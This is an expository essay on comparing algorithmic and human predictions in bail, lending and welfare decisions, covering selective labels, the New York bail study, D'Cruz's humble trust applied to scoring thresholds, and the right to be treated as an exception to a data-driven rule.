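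The formulas' record is more impressive because in most of the studies the experts had all of the formula's information and more, and they never had less. Grove and Meehl also looked for a field in which experts reliably win, but the eight studies in which experts did better had nothing obvious in common. However, almost half the studies were ties. Grove and Meehl think it fair to count ties for the formula because it is usually cheaper, but lower cost is not evidence of accuracy. A separate meta-analysis of 67 studies in mental health, *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), found only "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods.

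### Outcomes that nobody sees

Comparisons like these require the outcome of every case. Researchers can check the predictions of both counsellors and formulas against the grades students later got. In bail decisions, they can't check predictions about jailed defendants, who have no chance to miss a court date. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the outcome, or label, exists only for the people whom someone chose to release.

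The missing outcomes for detained defendants can make either human or machine judgement look better than it is. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records on paper. A judge meets them in court, releases 60 and detains 40, and 6 of the 60 miss a court date. The court's records would look the same whether the judge's impressions were informative or worthless, because they can't show how many of the 40 would have missed a court date if released.

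| | Impressions informative | Impressions worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Released, and missed court | 6 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| Detained, and would have missed court | 20 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| True number of misses if all 100 go free | 26 | 10 |
| Estimate if the detained resemble the released | 10 | 10 |
| Estimate if all the detained would have missed court | 46 | 46 |

A model that sees only the paper record must treat all 100 defendants alike. If it recommends releasing them all, an analyst who assumes that the detained defendants resemble the released ones will predict 10 misses. If the judge's impressions were informative, the true figure is 26, so this assumption makes the model look too good. An analyst who assumes that the judge was right about everyone in jail will predict 46, which is too high in both columns and makes the judge look too good. Counting only visible mistakes also favors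 the judge, because it gives 6 errors and omits the people detained needlessly, 20 in the first column and 36 in the second.

Lending has the same problem in two forms. A bank's records have gaps where the bank refused applicants and also, as *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes, where applicants turned down the terms they were offered, perhaps for reasons the bank cannot see.

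### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Courts that assign cases to judges at random offer a partial remedy. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 100 defendants this way, so the two groups should be much alike. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 11 miss court.

A model can now rank the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by predicted risk and "detain" the riskiest 20. If 10 of those 20 missed court, the remaining 70 account for only 8 misses. The model has released as many people as the strict judge, with three fewer misses, and the analyst did not have to guess any outcomes. This method is called contraction, because it starts with a large group of released defendants and shrinks it. It also avoids any argument over how to weigh detentions against missed court dates, because the number of detentions is fixed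 and only the number of misses differs.

The remedy is partial because the lenient judge has already removed 10 people, perhaps for good reasons that the model could not have seen. The test therefore measures a lenient judge followed by a model, and it cannot assess a policy more lenient than that judge's. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic. Most other corrections assume that everyone had some real chance of release, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this assumption fails when experts agree about whom to detain. When judges act on facts missing from the data, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets only a range of possible values unless it adds further assumptions. Releasing some people to learn about them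 would fill the gap more directly, but at a risk to others.

### The New York bail study

The best-known comparison of this kind is by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who used bail cases heard in New York City from 2008 to 2013. They trained an algorithm on the current charge, the defendant's criminal history and other facts available to the judge at the hearing, but not race, ethnicity or gender. The algorithm combined many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. New York was a good place for the test because state law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. The study's "crime rate" is mainly the rate at which defendants failed to return.

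In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms in the courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain how Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with missing outcomes. Kleinberg's team used the random assignment of cases to lenient and strict judges. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the team simulated results under several assumptions about how much information the judges had that the algorithm lacked.

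"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimates that an algorithm's bail decisions could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more failures to appear. The algorithm could reduce racial disparities at the same time. The estimate for jail numbers depends more on assumptions, because the algorithm would release many people whom judges had detained.

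The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people arrested for something minor and to treat low-risk people facing a serious charge as dangerous. They also released the very riskiest defendants almost as often as others with a considerably lower risk. The stricter judges jailed extra people from every level of predicted risk instead of concentrating on high-risk defendants. Their strictness added less safety than a supporter of precaution might expect, because many of the extra people they jailed would have returned to court anyway.

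Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data, 758,027 decisions, with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. At least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to the estimate quoted in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that replacing judges only in the kinds of case where they made these mistakes gave better results than leaving every decision to them. Replacing them everywhere gave ambiguous results, which depended on how detention was weighed against misconduct. These findings support a narrower policy than the headline figures might suggest, in which the algorithm takes over only where the evidence of human error is strong. That may leave many decisions with the judge.

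### A rule with two inputs

A much simpler rule may achieve a good part of the gain. Jung and colleagues studied 165,000 cases of non-violent offences from a large American city. Their rule gives each defendant up to 3 points for youth and up to 3 for past missed court dates, and releases anyone with 3 points or fewer. A judge could memorise the result. The judge would release defendants who have never missed a court date, those who have missed one if they are 31 or older, and those who have missed more if they are 51 or older, and would ask the rest for bail.

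The judges released 69% of defendants without bail, and 13.3% of all defendants failed to appear. The researchers estimate that under the rule, 79% would go free without bail and 13.0% would fail to appear. A third fewer people would need bail, which often means jail for those who cannot pay. For nearly every one of the 23 judges with at least 1,000 cases, the rule with a suitable threshold would release more people and still result in fewer failures to appear. The rule uses only two inputs but did about as well as complex models using 64.

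Much of the improvement comes from consistency. Some judges released over 90% of defendants and others only half, so a defendant's freedom depended heavily on which judge heard the case. Overall, the judges released young people with two or more missed court dates about as often as older people with one, although the younger group was a much higher risk.

The estimate still depends on filling in missing outcomes. Jung and colleagues used the actual outcome where the rule agreed with the judge and a statistical model's prediction where it didn't. Those predictions are reliable only if released and detained defendants with the same records are otherwise alike. As a check, they repeated the analysis separately for each judge. Some judges had agreed with the rule in nearly 80% of cases, so most of the outcomes needed were known, and the estimated rate of failure to appear was still between about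 12% and 14%. This makes a large hidden error less likely but doesn't rule one out.

### The tools that courts use

New York's judges used neither of these rules, and a research model's accuracy is poor evidence that the tool a court has bought is accurate. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, most risk tools in use are points systems built with older statistical methods. The only court or parole system they could find using more advanced machine learning was a parole board in Pennsylvania. More powerful methods may add little anyway, because the inputs are few and simple, such as age, pending charges and criminal record.

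The review finds mixed results when researchers compare such tools with people. A later analysis of the Wisconsin trial of the Public Safety Assessment found that the tool's recommendations were needlessly harsh and misclassified more defendants than judges did without it. Following the more accurate judge would have meant relying on the human judges in that court.

COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used for more than a million defendants, predicts reoffending no better than inexperienced online workers, according to *Psychological AI*. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment behind this claim and got the same result, but algorithms were more accurate than people on three other datasets. People did noticeably worse when they weren't told after each answer whether they were right. Judges seldom get such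 feedback, so the original experiment probably made human prediction look better than it is in court.

Human judges remain inconsistent in recent data. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in and around Houston. In similar cases, the same magistrate ruled the same way 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving defendants aged 24 or younger. If both were aiming at the same thing, at least one of them must have been badly wrong about young defendants.

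### The broken leg

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to following a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that the professor has broken a leg. We should ignore the formula, because broken legs are too rare to have appeared in the data and so it has no input for them.

People who favour the formula usually accept the example but doubt that experts can be trusted to find others like it. A broken leg is easy to verify and nearly conclusive, whereas a defendant's manner in court is neither. Suppose a formula is right in 800 cases out of 1,000, and 20 of its 200 errors involve a genuine exception. An expert who spots all 20 and changes nothing else raises the total to 820. But if the expert also sees exceptions in 60 ordinary cases, overruling the formula there will spoil about 49 correct predictions and fix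 about 11 wrong ones. The total then falls to about 782, below the formula's 800. In this example, the expert improves on the formula only by seeing fewer than about three false exceptions for every two real ones.

The New York study suggests that judges too often think they have found a broken leg, an unusual fact that justifies overriding a prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behavior. Following this model would have reduced crime more than following the judges. It kept the judges' general habits, including the bad ones, but dropped their departures from habit in particular cases. If those departures had mostly been responses to real broken legs, dropping them should have made the results worse.

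Some judges do make good use of additional facts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2025 study by Angelova and colleagues in which a minority of judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances. Their less successful colleagues were more likely to jail defendants with out-of-state addresses, which predict little.

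The Houston data also show that models miss real information. Manchanda and colleagues looked for rulings that no simple and reasonably accurate model of the magistrate could explain, and these made up between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's cases. They read the hearing records for a sample of these rulings and traced every one to an error in the data, charges in another county, or a detail that the magistrate mentioned but the database lacked. If a formula is given the wrong criminal record, a person at the hearing might catch the resulting mistake. But the study did not cover what the defendants did afterwards, so we can't use it to determine how often the magistrates' exceptions were justified.

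These are all factual exceptions, which would change the model's prediction if they were included in its inputs. A defendant's claim to be excused on moral grounds raises a different issue.

### Aims outside the prediction

A judge who appears to predict badly may be pursuing other aims. Sentencing judges consider deterrence and just punishment as well as the risk of reoffending. If we assess their decisions only by reoffending, we will count some deliberate choices as errors. Economists call this the omitted payoff problem. Kleinberg and colleagues reduced it by choosing a decision for which the law allowed only one aim, and they found that their results held even if judges had also cared about defendants' jobs and marriages. Few decisions are so narrow. A hospital allocating a bed or an employer choosing a trainee usually has several aims.

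The recorded outcome may also be a poor measure of the real one. Many studies measure reoffending by new arrests, which miss unreported crimes and depend on how heavily the police patrol an area. A model may beat a judge at predicting arrests without being better at predicting crime. Missed court dates are a more reliable measure, which is another reason to give the New York results more weight than most.

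*Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) treats accuracy as one of four benchmarks for machine decisions, alongside fairness, transparency and privacy. Someone who favours the better predictor can accept this and have the court choose and weigh its aims while the model supplies the probability. This works well when the aims are few and somebody is willing to state them, but less well when judges discover what matters only by hearing the case, because no one can then write the aims down in advance.

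### Outcomes that nobody predicts well

Sometimes the more accurate judge is not accurate enough to be much use. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict how several thousand American families were doing when a child reached 15, using almost 13,000 variables collected since the child's birth. The best entries explained about a fifth of the variation in school grades and material hardship, and only about a twentieth in other outcomes such as eviction. These entries were hardly better than a simple formula with four inputs.

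Sunstein (2025), in *Imperfect Oracle*, argues that AI can make better judgements than people in important ways because it can avoid both human bias and noise, the unwanted variation between judgements. But he expects some outcomes to remain unpredictable however good AI becomes, and in those cases people may do about as well as the machine. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* examines one setting where people and the algorithm performed comparably, and warns that too much confidence in an algorithm can then make matters worse.

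Bail is somewhere in between. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pre-trial tools with AUCs between 64% and 73%. The bank's score in the first loan example had an AUC of about 92%, and the bank misjudged about 16% of each group when both kinds of error cost the same. With an AUC of 70% and the same kind of bell-shaped curves, it would have misjudged about 36% of each.

A high cost ratio makes the weakness much more serious. At ten to one, the bank with the good score could still lend to 44% of those who would repay. With the weaker score it would lend to about 0.3% of them, because hardly anyone could produce strong enough evidence to pass the threshold. A loan officer who applied the same costs but predicted even less well would not help these applicants. To help them, the bank would have to gather better evidence or reconsider the ratio.

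## The case for humble trust

Jason D'Cruz argues that distrust is risky because it can wrong an innocent person and often hides the evidence that would correct it. A bank that refuses a loan, for example, rules out a default but never sees whether the applicant would have repaid. D'Cruz proposed humble trust in 2019 as a way to handle these risks, and he later applied the idea to machines with Knowles, Richards and Kush Varshney.

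### What distrust does

Distrust is more than the absence of trust. Most people neither trust nor distrust their colleagues with their savings, because they have no evidence either way. In *Reasons to Renounce Distrust*, D'Cruz describes distrust as a protective stance in which we refuse to depend on someone, or wish we didn't have to, because we see them as hostile, incompetent or lacking integrity.

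Distrusting people therefore means thinking badly of them. D'Cruz, in *Trust and Distrust*, cites the philosopher Katherine Hawley's observation that we owe people an apology for wrongly distrusting them, but not for failing to notice that they are reliably sociable. A refused loan could be either kind of mistake. A bank that requires a 91% chance of repayment will refuse an applicant whose chance it estimates at 88%, though the loan officer may think well of that person. The applicant sees only the refusal and may take it as an accusation.

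D'Cruz's first worry is that distrust biases how we interpret other people. The philosopher Trudy Govier notes that once we distrust someone, we tend to dismiss even their good behaviour as misleading. Another philosopher, Karen Jones, gives the example of American police often stopping young black men who have done nothing. Jones adds that distrust can outlast the belief behind it, so we may accept that someone is trustworthy and still be too anxious to rely on them. Distrust also spreads from one vivid case to a whole group.

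Someone who reads all the evidence this way will rarely find a reason to change, so distrust perpetuates itself. It can also make people less trustworthy, because those who can't earn trust whatever they do have less reason to try. They get fewer chances to prove to themselves that they deserve trust, and they miss the encouragement of other people's confidence. The philosopher Laurence Thomas, writing in 1990 about white Americans' fear of black men, argued that hardly anyone can live morally without some social affirmation.

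Distrust can also insult the person who is distrusted. In October 2016 a man lost consciousness on a flight from Detroit to Minneapolis, and Dr Cross, a black doctor sitting two rows away, offered to help. A flight attendant told her to put her hand down because the crew wanted "actual physicians". The delay put the patient at risk, but Cross would have had good reason to complain even if another doctor had reached him at once.

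These harms affect different parts of the threshold rule. Insult and demoralisation increase D, the harm done by misplaced distrust. Biased interpretation leads the decision maker to underestimate p, the chance that the person will do what they should.

### Why experience fails to correct distrust

We usually find out if someone we trusted lets us down, but not if someone we refused to trust would have been reliable. The psychologists Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning tested the effect of this one-sided feedback in *Why So Cynical?* (2010).

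Dean's *The Trust Gap* describes an experiment in which 120 participants watched short videos of 56 strangers and, for each one, decided whether to keep €7.50 or hand it over. Handing it over raised the sum to €30, which the stranger could share equally or keep. Trusting therefore paid on average if more than half of the strangers would share. The participants thought 52% would share, but 80% did, so trusting a stranger returned €12 on average.

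Some participants never learned what the strangers did, others learned only about the strangers they had trusted, and a third group learned about everyone. The third group raised its estimate to 71% and handed over the money about 70% of the time. In *Trust as a personal resource*, Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues report that the other two groups failed to notice that their pessimism was unfounded, and that full feedback made the bias disappear. However, 71% is still below 80%, and the original abstract describes only a reduction in the bias.

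People who saw most of their trust rewarded did not become more optimistic, possibly because they credited their own skill at choosing whom to trust and went on thinking badly of those they had not trusted. A bank could make the same mistake by treating a low default rate among its borrowers as proof that it was right about the people it refused.

Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* mentions a rival explanation, that people underrate others as a precaution against serious mistakes. But a decision maker who lowers the estimate for safety and then applies a strict threshold counts the same danger twice. Suppose a loan applicant has a 95% chance of repaying and the threshold is 91%. A loan officer who cautiously puts the chance at 90% will refuse the loan, even though the threshold already allows for the high cost of a default.

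People also behave more trustingly than their beliefs would suggest. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust versus Rationality*, describe two similar experiments in which participants thought that 45% and 59% of partners would return money, when 79% and 90% did. Participants also stated the odds they would need to make an equivalent bet. By those answers, only 30% should have handed over the money, but 64% and 56% did. Many felt that they ought to trust and were reluctant to insult a stranger by refusing. A scoring model isn't affected by this reluctance, so if its estimates are too low, it will refuse too many people unless the deployer accounts for the insult of being refused when setting the threshold.

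These games support a mechanism that could keep a lender pessimistic if the lender starts out that way. They don't show that lenders underrate applicants, because banks have default records, and a borrower who defaults breaks a promise, whereas the strangers in the videos had promised nothing.

### The three parts of humble trust

Knowles and colleagues quote D'Cruz's description of the practice, which has three parts:

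- Skepticism about whether our own feelings of trust and distrust are justified.
- Curiosity about who might respond well to trust, and in what circumstances.
- Commitment to avoiding distrust of people who are trustworthy.

D'Cruz suggests that we can give up distrust by entrusting someone with something we value, even while we are still afraid. That gives the other person a chance to show how they respond, and a good response may change how we feel. Humble trust does not require us to stop feeling suspicious, since we cannot directly control our feelings, and it does not mean trusting everyone.

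Trust extended in this way can backfire. The philosopher H. J. N. Horsburgh recommended "therapeutic trust", relying on people partly to help them become more trustworthy. D'Cruz worries that therapeutic trust may only be a pretence of trust. He cites Pamela Hieronymi's point that its effect depends on how the trusted person sees the truster's doubts. A second chance may be welcome to a borrower who has missed payments but seem high-handed to one who has done nothing wrong.

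Philosophers also disagree about whether trust should depend on evidence alone. Hieronymi holds that we fully trust someone to do something only to the extent that we believe they will do it. Victoria McGeer thinks it is irresponsible to treat trust as only a response to evidence. A bank can avoid taking sides by keeping its beliefs separate from its actions. It can estimate p as accurately as possible and still accept more people because it gives more weight to wrongful refusals. It should not raise its estimates to be kind, because a model that overestimates everyone's chances is miscalibrated.

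The bank also should not raise p just because people respond well to trust. Its repayment records come from people who received loans, so they already include any such effect among similar borrowers. Raising p could be justified for kinds of people the bank has never lent to, but the bank would need to test this.

### From people to machines

Knowles and colleagues accept that a model has no beliefs or fears. They call a model distrustful when its owner gives it a precautionary setting, and they think people can reasonably attribute that distrust to the owner. They apply the three parts of D'Cruz's humble trust to a model's inputs, its missing outcomes, and its costs and threshold.

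Knowles and colleagues focus much of their argument on what happens after a refusal. A low credit score can make it harder to rent a flat or get a mobile phone, raise the price of car insurance, and count against someone applying for a job. Not getting the job then makes it harder to pay bills, which may lower the score again. The score also leaves out circumstances. If someone misses payments while in hospital, a landlord who checks the score learns about the missed payments but not the illness. Knowles and colleagues compare this to the fundamental attribution error, attributing behaviour to character when the situation explains it.

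Refusals also change the facts that later models use. A person who can't rent in a wealthy area may move to a poorer one, and another model may count the new postcode against them. Someone rejected by several employers may become long-term unemployed, and a CV filter may then reject them for that.

A refusal is evidence about a person, but others can easily read too much into it. In the first loan example, the bank that lost as much from turning away a good borrower as from making a bad loan refused 500 people, of whom 79 (16%) would have repaid. The bank that lost ten times as much from a bad loan refused 772, of whom 280 (36%) would have repaid. Suppose that people who repay loans also pay their rent. A landlord who hears that the second bank refused an applicant, but assumes that both mistakes cost a bank the same, will put the applicant's chance of paying rent at 16% instead of 36%.

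Several refusals make the problem worse. If three strict banks use the same score, the second and third refusals add no information, so the right figure is still 36%. A landlord who treats them as three independent judgements will again arrive at about 16%. A threshold that suits one lender can therefore cause wider harm when other people use its refusals without knowing how strict the lender was or what evidence it had.

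People who try to escape distrust may make things worse for themselves. D'Cruz describes a shopper who zips up their bags and keeps their hands in view, which can look suspicious because confidence tricksters also work hard to seem honest. Similarly, Knowles and colleagues warn that someone who pays an agency to improve their credit score may later be assessed by a model that penalises this.

In the last step of the argument, people come to distrust the machines that distrust them. Repeated refusals may cause resentment, discourage people from trying to prove themselves, and lead to contempt for AI as a whole. Knowles and colleagues suggest this is one reason many people prefer a human decision maker even when AI is more accurate.

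### Three public-sector failures

Knowles and colleagues illustrate the harm with three scandals. Virginia Eubanks describes one of them in *Automating Inequality*. A governor of Indiana who considered the welfare system wasteful and fraudulent funded an automated system to cut costs by finding people to remove from benefits. Thousands of people lost benefits they were entitled to, officially for "failure to cooperate in establishing eligibility", which could mean an honest mistake or a single missing signature. Some could no longer afford food or life-saving treatment.

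Dutch authorities used a self-learning system to look for fraud in childcare benefit claims. The system used questionable risk indicators, and the authorities penalised many innocent people. Some fell heavily into debt, some lost their children to care, and some killed themselves.

In 2000, the British Post Office introduced accounting software called Horizon, which began to report shortfalls at some branches. The Post Office assumed that the people running those branches had taken the money. It made them pay the difference, and more than 700 were prosecuted. The software was faulty, and courts later quashed convictions. At least four people reportedly took their own lives.

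Excessive caution explains these cases to different degrees and fits Indiana best. A deployer that mainly wants to cut spending has little reason to count wrongful refusals as a harm, because they save as much money as correct ones. If it gives them no weight, D is zero and the threshold C/(C + D) is 100%, so one missing signature is enough to refuse a claim.

The Dutch case combined poor evidence with severe consequences. Moving a threshold can't turn a bad risk indicator into a good one, but how cautious the authorities should have been also depended on what happened to the people the system flagged. If a wrong flag had led only to a phone call, it would have done little harm, and flagging many people might have been reasonable. But a wrong flag could ruin a family, so D was enormous and the authorities needed much stronger evidence.

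The main errors were in the Horizon software and in the Post Office's confidence in it, so the managers needed the Post Office to be more cautious about the software. Horizon had no trust threshold to relax, because it did not predict whether anyone was honest. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 branch managers steal, that every theft produces a shortfall, and that the software wrongly reports a shortfall at 2% of honest branches. About 25 managers will show a shortfall, and 20 of them will be innocent. An investigator who thinks the software is never wrong will be certain that all 25 are guilty. Even the criminal standard of proof won't protect the innocent if everyone is wrong about the strength of the evidence. D'Cruz's warning about biased interpretation still applies, since a belief that managers were stealing would make it easier to overlook signs of a software fault.

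### Whose costs count

The strict threshold is right if the bank's ratio of ten to one accounts for every harm. The case against strictness must therefore be that the bank has left out harms to other people. Knowles and colleagues recommend weighing the two harms more evenly, but an even balance has no special merit, because the ratio should match the size of the harms.

Suppose each wrongful refusal costs the bank 1 unit and the applicant another 4. D then rises from 1 to 5, and the bar falls from 91% to 67%. The table shows the results per 1,000 applicants in the first loan example, where half would repay.

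| | Bank counts only its own costs | Bank also counts applicants' costs |
|---|---|---|
| Required chance of repayment | 91% | 67% |
| Repayers refused | 280 | 128 |
| Defaulters accepted | 8 | 45 |
| Cost to the bank | 359 | 574 |
| Cost to refused repayers | 1,120 | 514 |
| Total | 1,479 | 1,087 |

The more trusting policy gives loans to 152 more people who repay them and reduces the total cost by about a quarter, but it costs the bank an extra 215 units. Knowles and colleagues admit that misplaced distrust is difficult to connect to an organisation's profits, and think the moral case is clearer. They suggest that the organisation may suffer too, since people who learn of its mistakes may stop trusting it altogether. If that loss is small, an appeal to humility alone probably won't persuade a lender with competitors to change its threshold. A government might require the change by law or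 pay for part of the risk.

The same accounting must include everyone harmed by misplaced trust. A borrower who defaults may lose a car or a home. If that harm is 10 units, C rises to 20 and the bar returns to 80%. In bail decisions, a judge who releases a defendant mainly risks the safety of other people, who have no say in the matter. Gandhi wrote that brave people disdain distrust, and D'Cruz asks in reply what right we have to be brave on behalf of others who are more exposed than we are. The risk to others doesn't make detention right, because detention also harms the defendant, who didn't choose it.

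### Whether strict thresholds depend on weak evidence

Knowles and colleagues' second objection would hold even if the harms were weighed correctly. They claim that weak correlations dominate in the tail of the scores and conclude that a strict threshold makes a model oversensitive to minor signs of untrustworthiness.

Their own curves support the opposite conclusion, because a higher score on them is always stronger evidence, as in the loan example. The strict bank refuses many people whose evidence is favourable but not favourable enough.

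Part of the complaint still holds, though. Suppose that a meaningless mark against some applicants, such as a missing signature, lowers their scores by 0.3. At the equal-cost threshold, the mark would deny loans to about 10% of the repayers who would otherwise have been approved. At the strict threshold it would deny loans to about 26%, because a larger share of the people who pass do so narrowly. An irrelevant advantage can also push someone's score above the threshold. Knowles and colleagues mention a hiring tool that rated candidates higher if they had a bookcase behind them in a video interview.

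Data is also scarce in the tail, so the bank could easily put its 91% bar in the wrong place. Suppose it has full records for 1,000 past applicants and looks at those whose scores fell within 0.1 of its threshold. With a threshold of 1, it would expect to find about 24 defaulters and 24 repayers. With a threshold of 2.15, it would expect about 4 defaulters and 39 repayers. If it happened to find 2 defaulters instead of 4, the repayment rate there would look like 95%, and if it found 6, 87%.

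But this kind of error can make the bank too lenient as well as too strict. Scarce data is therefore a reason to think that extreme thresholds are unreliable, but not that they lean towards distrust. They would lean that way only if the model or the people setting the threshold had some further bias, such as the pessimistic prior discussed earlier.

### Whether refusals make the public distrust AI

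Knowles and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by BCS, the British professional body for computing, in which most respondents did not trust algorithms to make decisions about any aspect of their lives. They call their explanation of such attitudes a novel theory and support it with philosophy, social science and examples, but do not test it.

Experiments show that people dislike not being trusted. In *The Detrimental Effects of No Trust* (2021), participants learned that another player had not let them divide some money. They reacted more emotionally, and behaved differently, when the other player had actively refused to trust them than when that player had withheld trust by doing nothing. Fetchenhauer and colleagues describe a study that followed nearly 20,000 Americans for four years. Cynical people experienced more disrespect, and people who experienced disrespect became more cynical. These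 studies make the theory plausible, but they concern trust between people.

The theory also has to explain why people would prefer a human. Loan officers refuse applicants too, and a bank can give its officers and its model the same threshold. If refusals alone caused distrust, people should distrust strict officers as much as strict models. Perhaps people resent a machine's refusal more because they can't argue with it or understand it. In that case, giving people a hearing would raise public trust more than lowering the threshold. People may also distrust AI because they have read about scandals like the three above, even if an automated system has never refused them.

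A direct test could compare applicants just above and just below a lender's threshold, who should be much alike apart from the decision. If Knowles and colleagues are right, the refused applicants should become more distrustful of other AI systems. To separate the effect of being distrusted from disappointment, researchers could randomly vary whether a person or a model announced the refusal and whether the announcement cited the applicant's unreliability. Until someone finds such an effect, the argument for lower thresholds is safer if it relies on the direct harm to refused people.

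### When distrust is a virtue

Several philosophers defend distrust. Russell Hardin traces political liberalism to the distrust of thinkers such as Locke, Hume and Madison, who wanted to limit governments they expected to abuse their power. Meena Krishnamurthy argues that distrust can protect people from tyranny. Her example is Martin Luther King's distrust of white moderates, who said they supported civil rights but could not be relied on to act. Erich Matthes goes further and regards a healthy distrust of elected representatives as part of democracy itself, whether or not it prevents abuse.

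Brennan (2023), in *Skepticism, the Virtue of Preemptive Distrust*, extends this defence to everyday life under oppression. When many people hold prejudices against a group, or institutions work against it, members of the group do well to be wary before they have evidence about a particular person. Brennan calls this wariness skepticism, meaning doubt about other people, whereas D'Cruz uses the word for doubt about one's own attitudes. Brennan adds a supporting virtue of steadfastness, which keeps people from giving up their wariness at the first friendly gesture.

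Brennan admits that these virtues can harm the people who have them. He borrows the philosopher Lisa Tessman's term "burdened virtues" for traits that help people survive oppression but may prevent them from living well. In his example, an engineer called Rabia succeeds in a hostile profession because she learns not to trust colleagues, some of whom befriend her to sabotage her work. The same habit leaves her unable to confide in anyone, and her friendships suffer. Constant wariness is tiring, and it can drive away people who deserve trust.

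This defence mostly concerns distrust of people with more power, whereas Knowles and colleagues ask the powerful to be careful about distrusting those below them. A welfare agency can therefore practise humble trust towards claimants while claimants remain wary of the agency. The difference in power also affects how much harm a mistake does. If the agency wrongly distrusts a claimant, that person may go without food. A claimant's mistaken distrust may lead them to miss out on help, but it seldom does the agency much harm.

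The two views conflict over what to do about public distrust of AI. Knowles and colleagues want to restore trust with measures such as ethics review boards and explanations of refusals. Brennan warns that people who respond too readily to signs of trustworthiness are easy to manipulate. For example, a lender could set up an ethics board and write sympathetic refusal letters without changing any decisions. Applicants would have good reason to stay distrustful until they could see that the lender was refusing fewer people who would have repaid.

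## The case for treating people as possible exceptions

Lowering a threshold helps applicants who fell just short of the old one, but not an applicant with a very low score and an unusual explanation for it, who needs someone to check whether the rule fits their case. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, argue that people have a right to this check. When a decision could seriously harm someone, the decision maker should presume that the rule does not fit that person, and may do the harm only after taking enough care to rule this out. The care required depends on the harm, and a cursory look is enough when little is at stake.

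American law already has something similar for the worst punishments. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled against automatic death sentences because a court must first consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the crime. Cen and Raghavan trace this idea to a form of dignity that requires respect for what is particular about each person. They think "dignity" alone is too vague to protect anyone from a model, since courts have used the word in conflicting ways. They therefore try to state more exactly what a decision maker must do.

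### How exceptions arise

High accuracy does not remove the need for the check, because accuracy is an average. A model that is right about 95% of people may be badly wrong about the person in front of the judge. Cen and Raghavan describe four ways this can happen:

- **Sampling bias.** Some kinds of people are scarce in the training data. A medical model may have seen only one patient with a rare condition.
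- **Limited capacity.** The model is too simple for the pattern. A straight line fitted to a curve may be close for most people and far off for those at the ends.
- **Distribution shift.** The deployer uses the model on people unlike those it learned from, as when a British court uses a model trained on American cases.
- **Partial observability.** The decisive fact is not among the inputs. A computer science department that looks only at applicants' degree subjects and grades will miss a good candidate who learned the subject at work.

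A deployer can look for the first three by counting similar cases, trying a more flexible model and testing it locally. The fourth is harder to detect because the data may not show that anything is missing. Meehl's professor with the broken leg was an exception of this kind.

### Three factors in one bail decision

The right requires a decision maker to consider harm, individualization and uncertainty. Individualization is how fully a rule uses the relevant information about a particular person. Uncertainty has two parts. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more information can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance events that nobody could foresee at the time of the decision.

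Suppose a 24-year-old defendant has missed two court dates. The two-input bail rule described earlier would require her to post bail, which she cannot afford. In the court's records, 60% of 2,000 released defendants with her age and history missed court again. She says she was in hospital on both dates.

The harm of jailing her is high, since she could lose her job and her home. The rule is not very individualized, because it counts her missed dates but not the reasons for them. Suppose the court looks only at defendants who had missed dates while in hospital, and finds just ten, four of whom missed court again. That suggests a risk of 40%, but with so few cases the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The figure of 60% was accurate to within about two percentage points, but it described a less relevant group. Adding a detail has reduced the epistemic uncertainty that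 comes from ignoring her circumstances, but increased the uncertainty that comes from having few cases. Cen and Raghavan make the same point about a medical model that compares patients with similar past patients and finds fewer matches as the description gets more detailed.

If the court jails only people who are more likely than not to miss court, the broad figure supports jail and the narrow one supports release, though without much confidence. Cen and Raghavan say that a decision maker with this much doubt should choose the less harmful option, which here is release. The bank that knew only that an applicant's chance of repaying was between 85% and 97% had a similar doubt and refused the loan. The right to be an exception is therefore also a precautionary rule, but it protects the decision subject.

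It gives less guidance when the danger is violence, because releasing the defendant might then do more harm than detaining them. Cen and Raghavan do not say how to measure harm, so a court would still have to decide how heavily to weigh one harm against the other.

More information would not always help. An extreme example is confining a newborn for life because of a prediction that the child will commit murder. The prediction could use everything knowable at birth and still be far too uncertain to justify the harm.

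### What invoking the right requires

A defendant who invokes the right does not have to prove that the prediction was wrong, which she could not do from jail. The right depends on whether the court took enough care, so tossing a coin would violate it even if the coin gave the correct answer, while a careful court could respect it and still make a mistake. A defendant cannot overturn a decision just because she dislikes it, and the right does not forbid the use of models.

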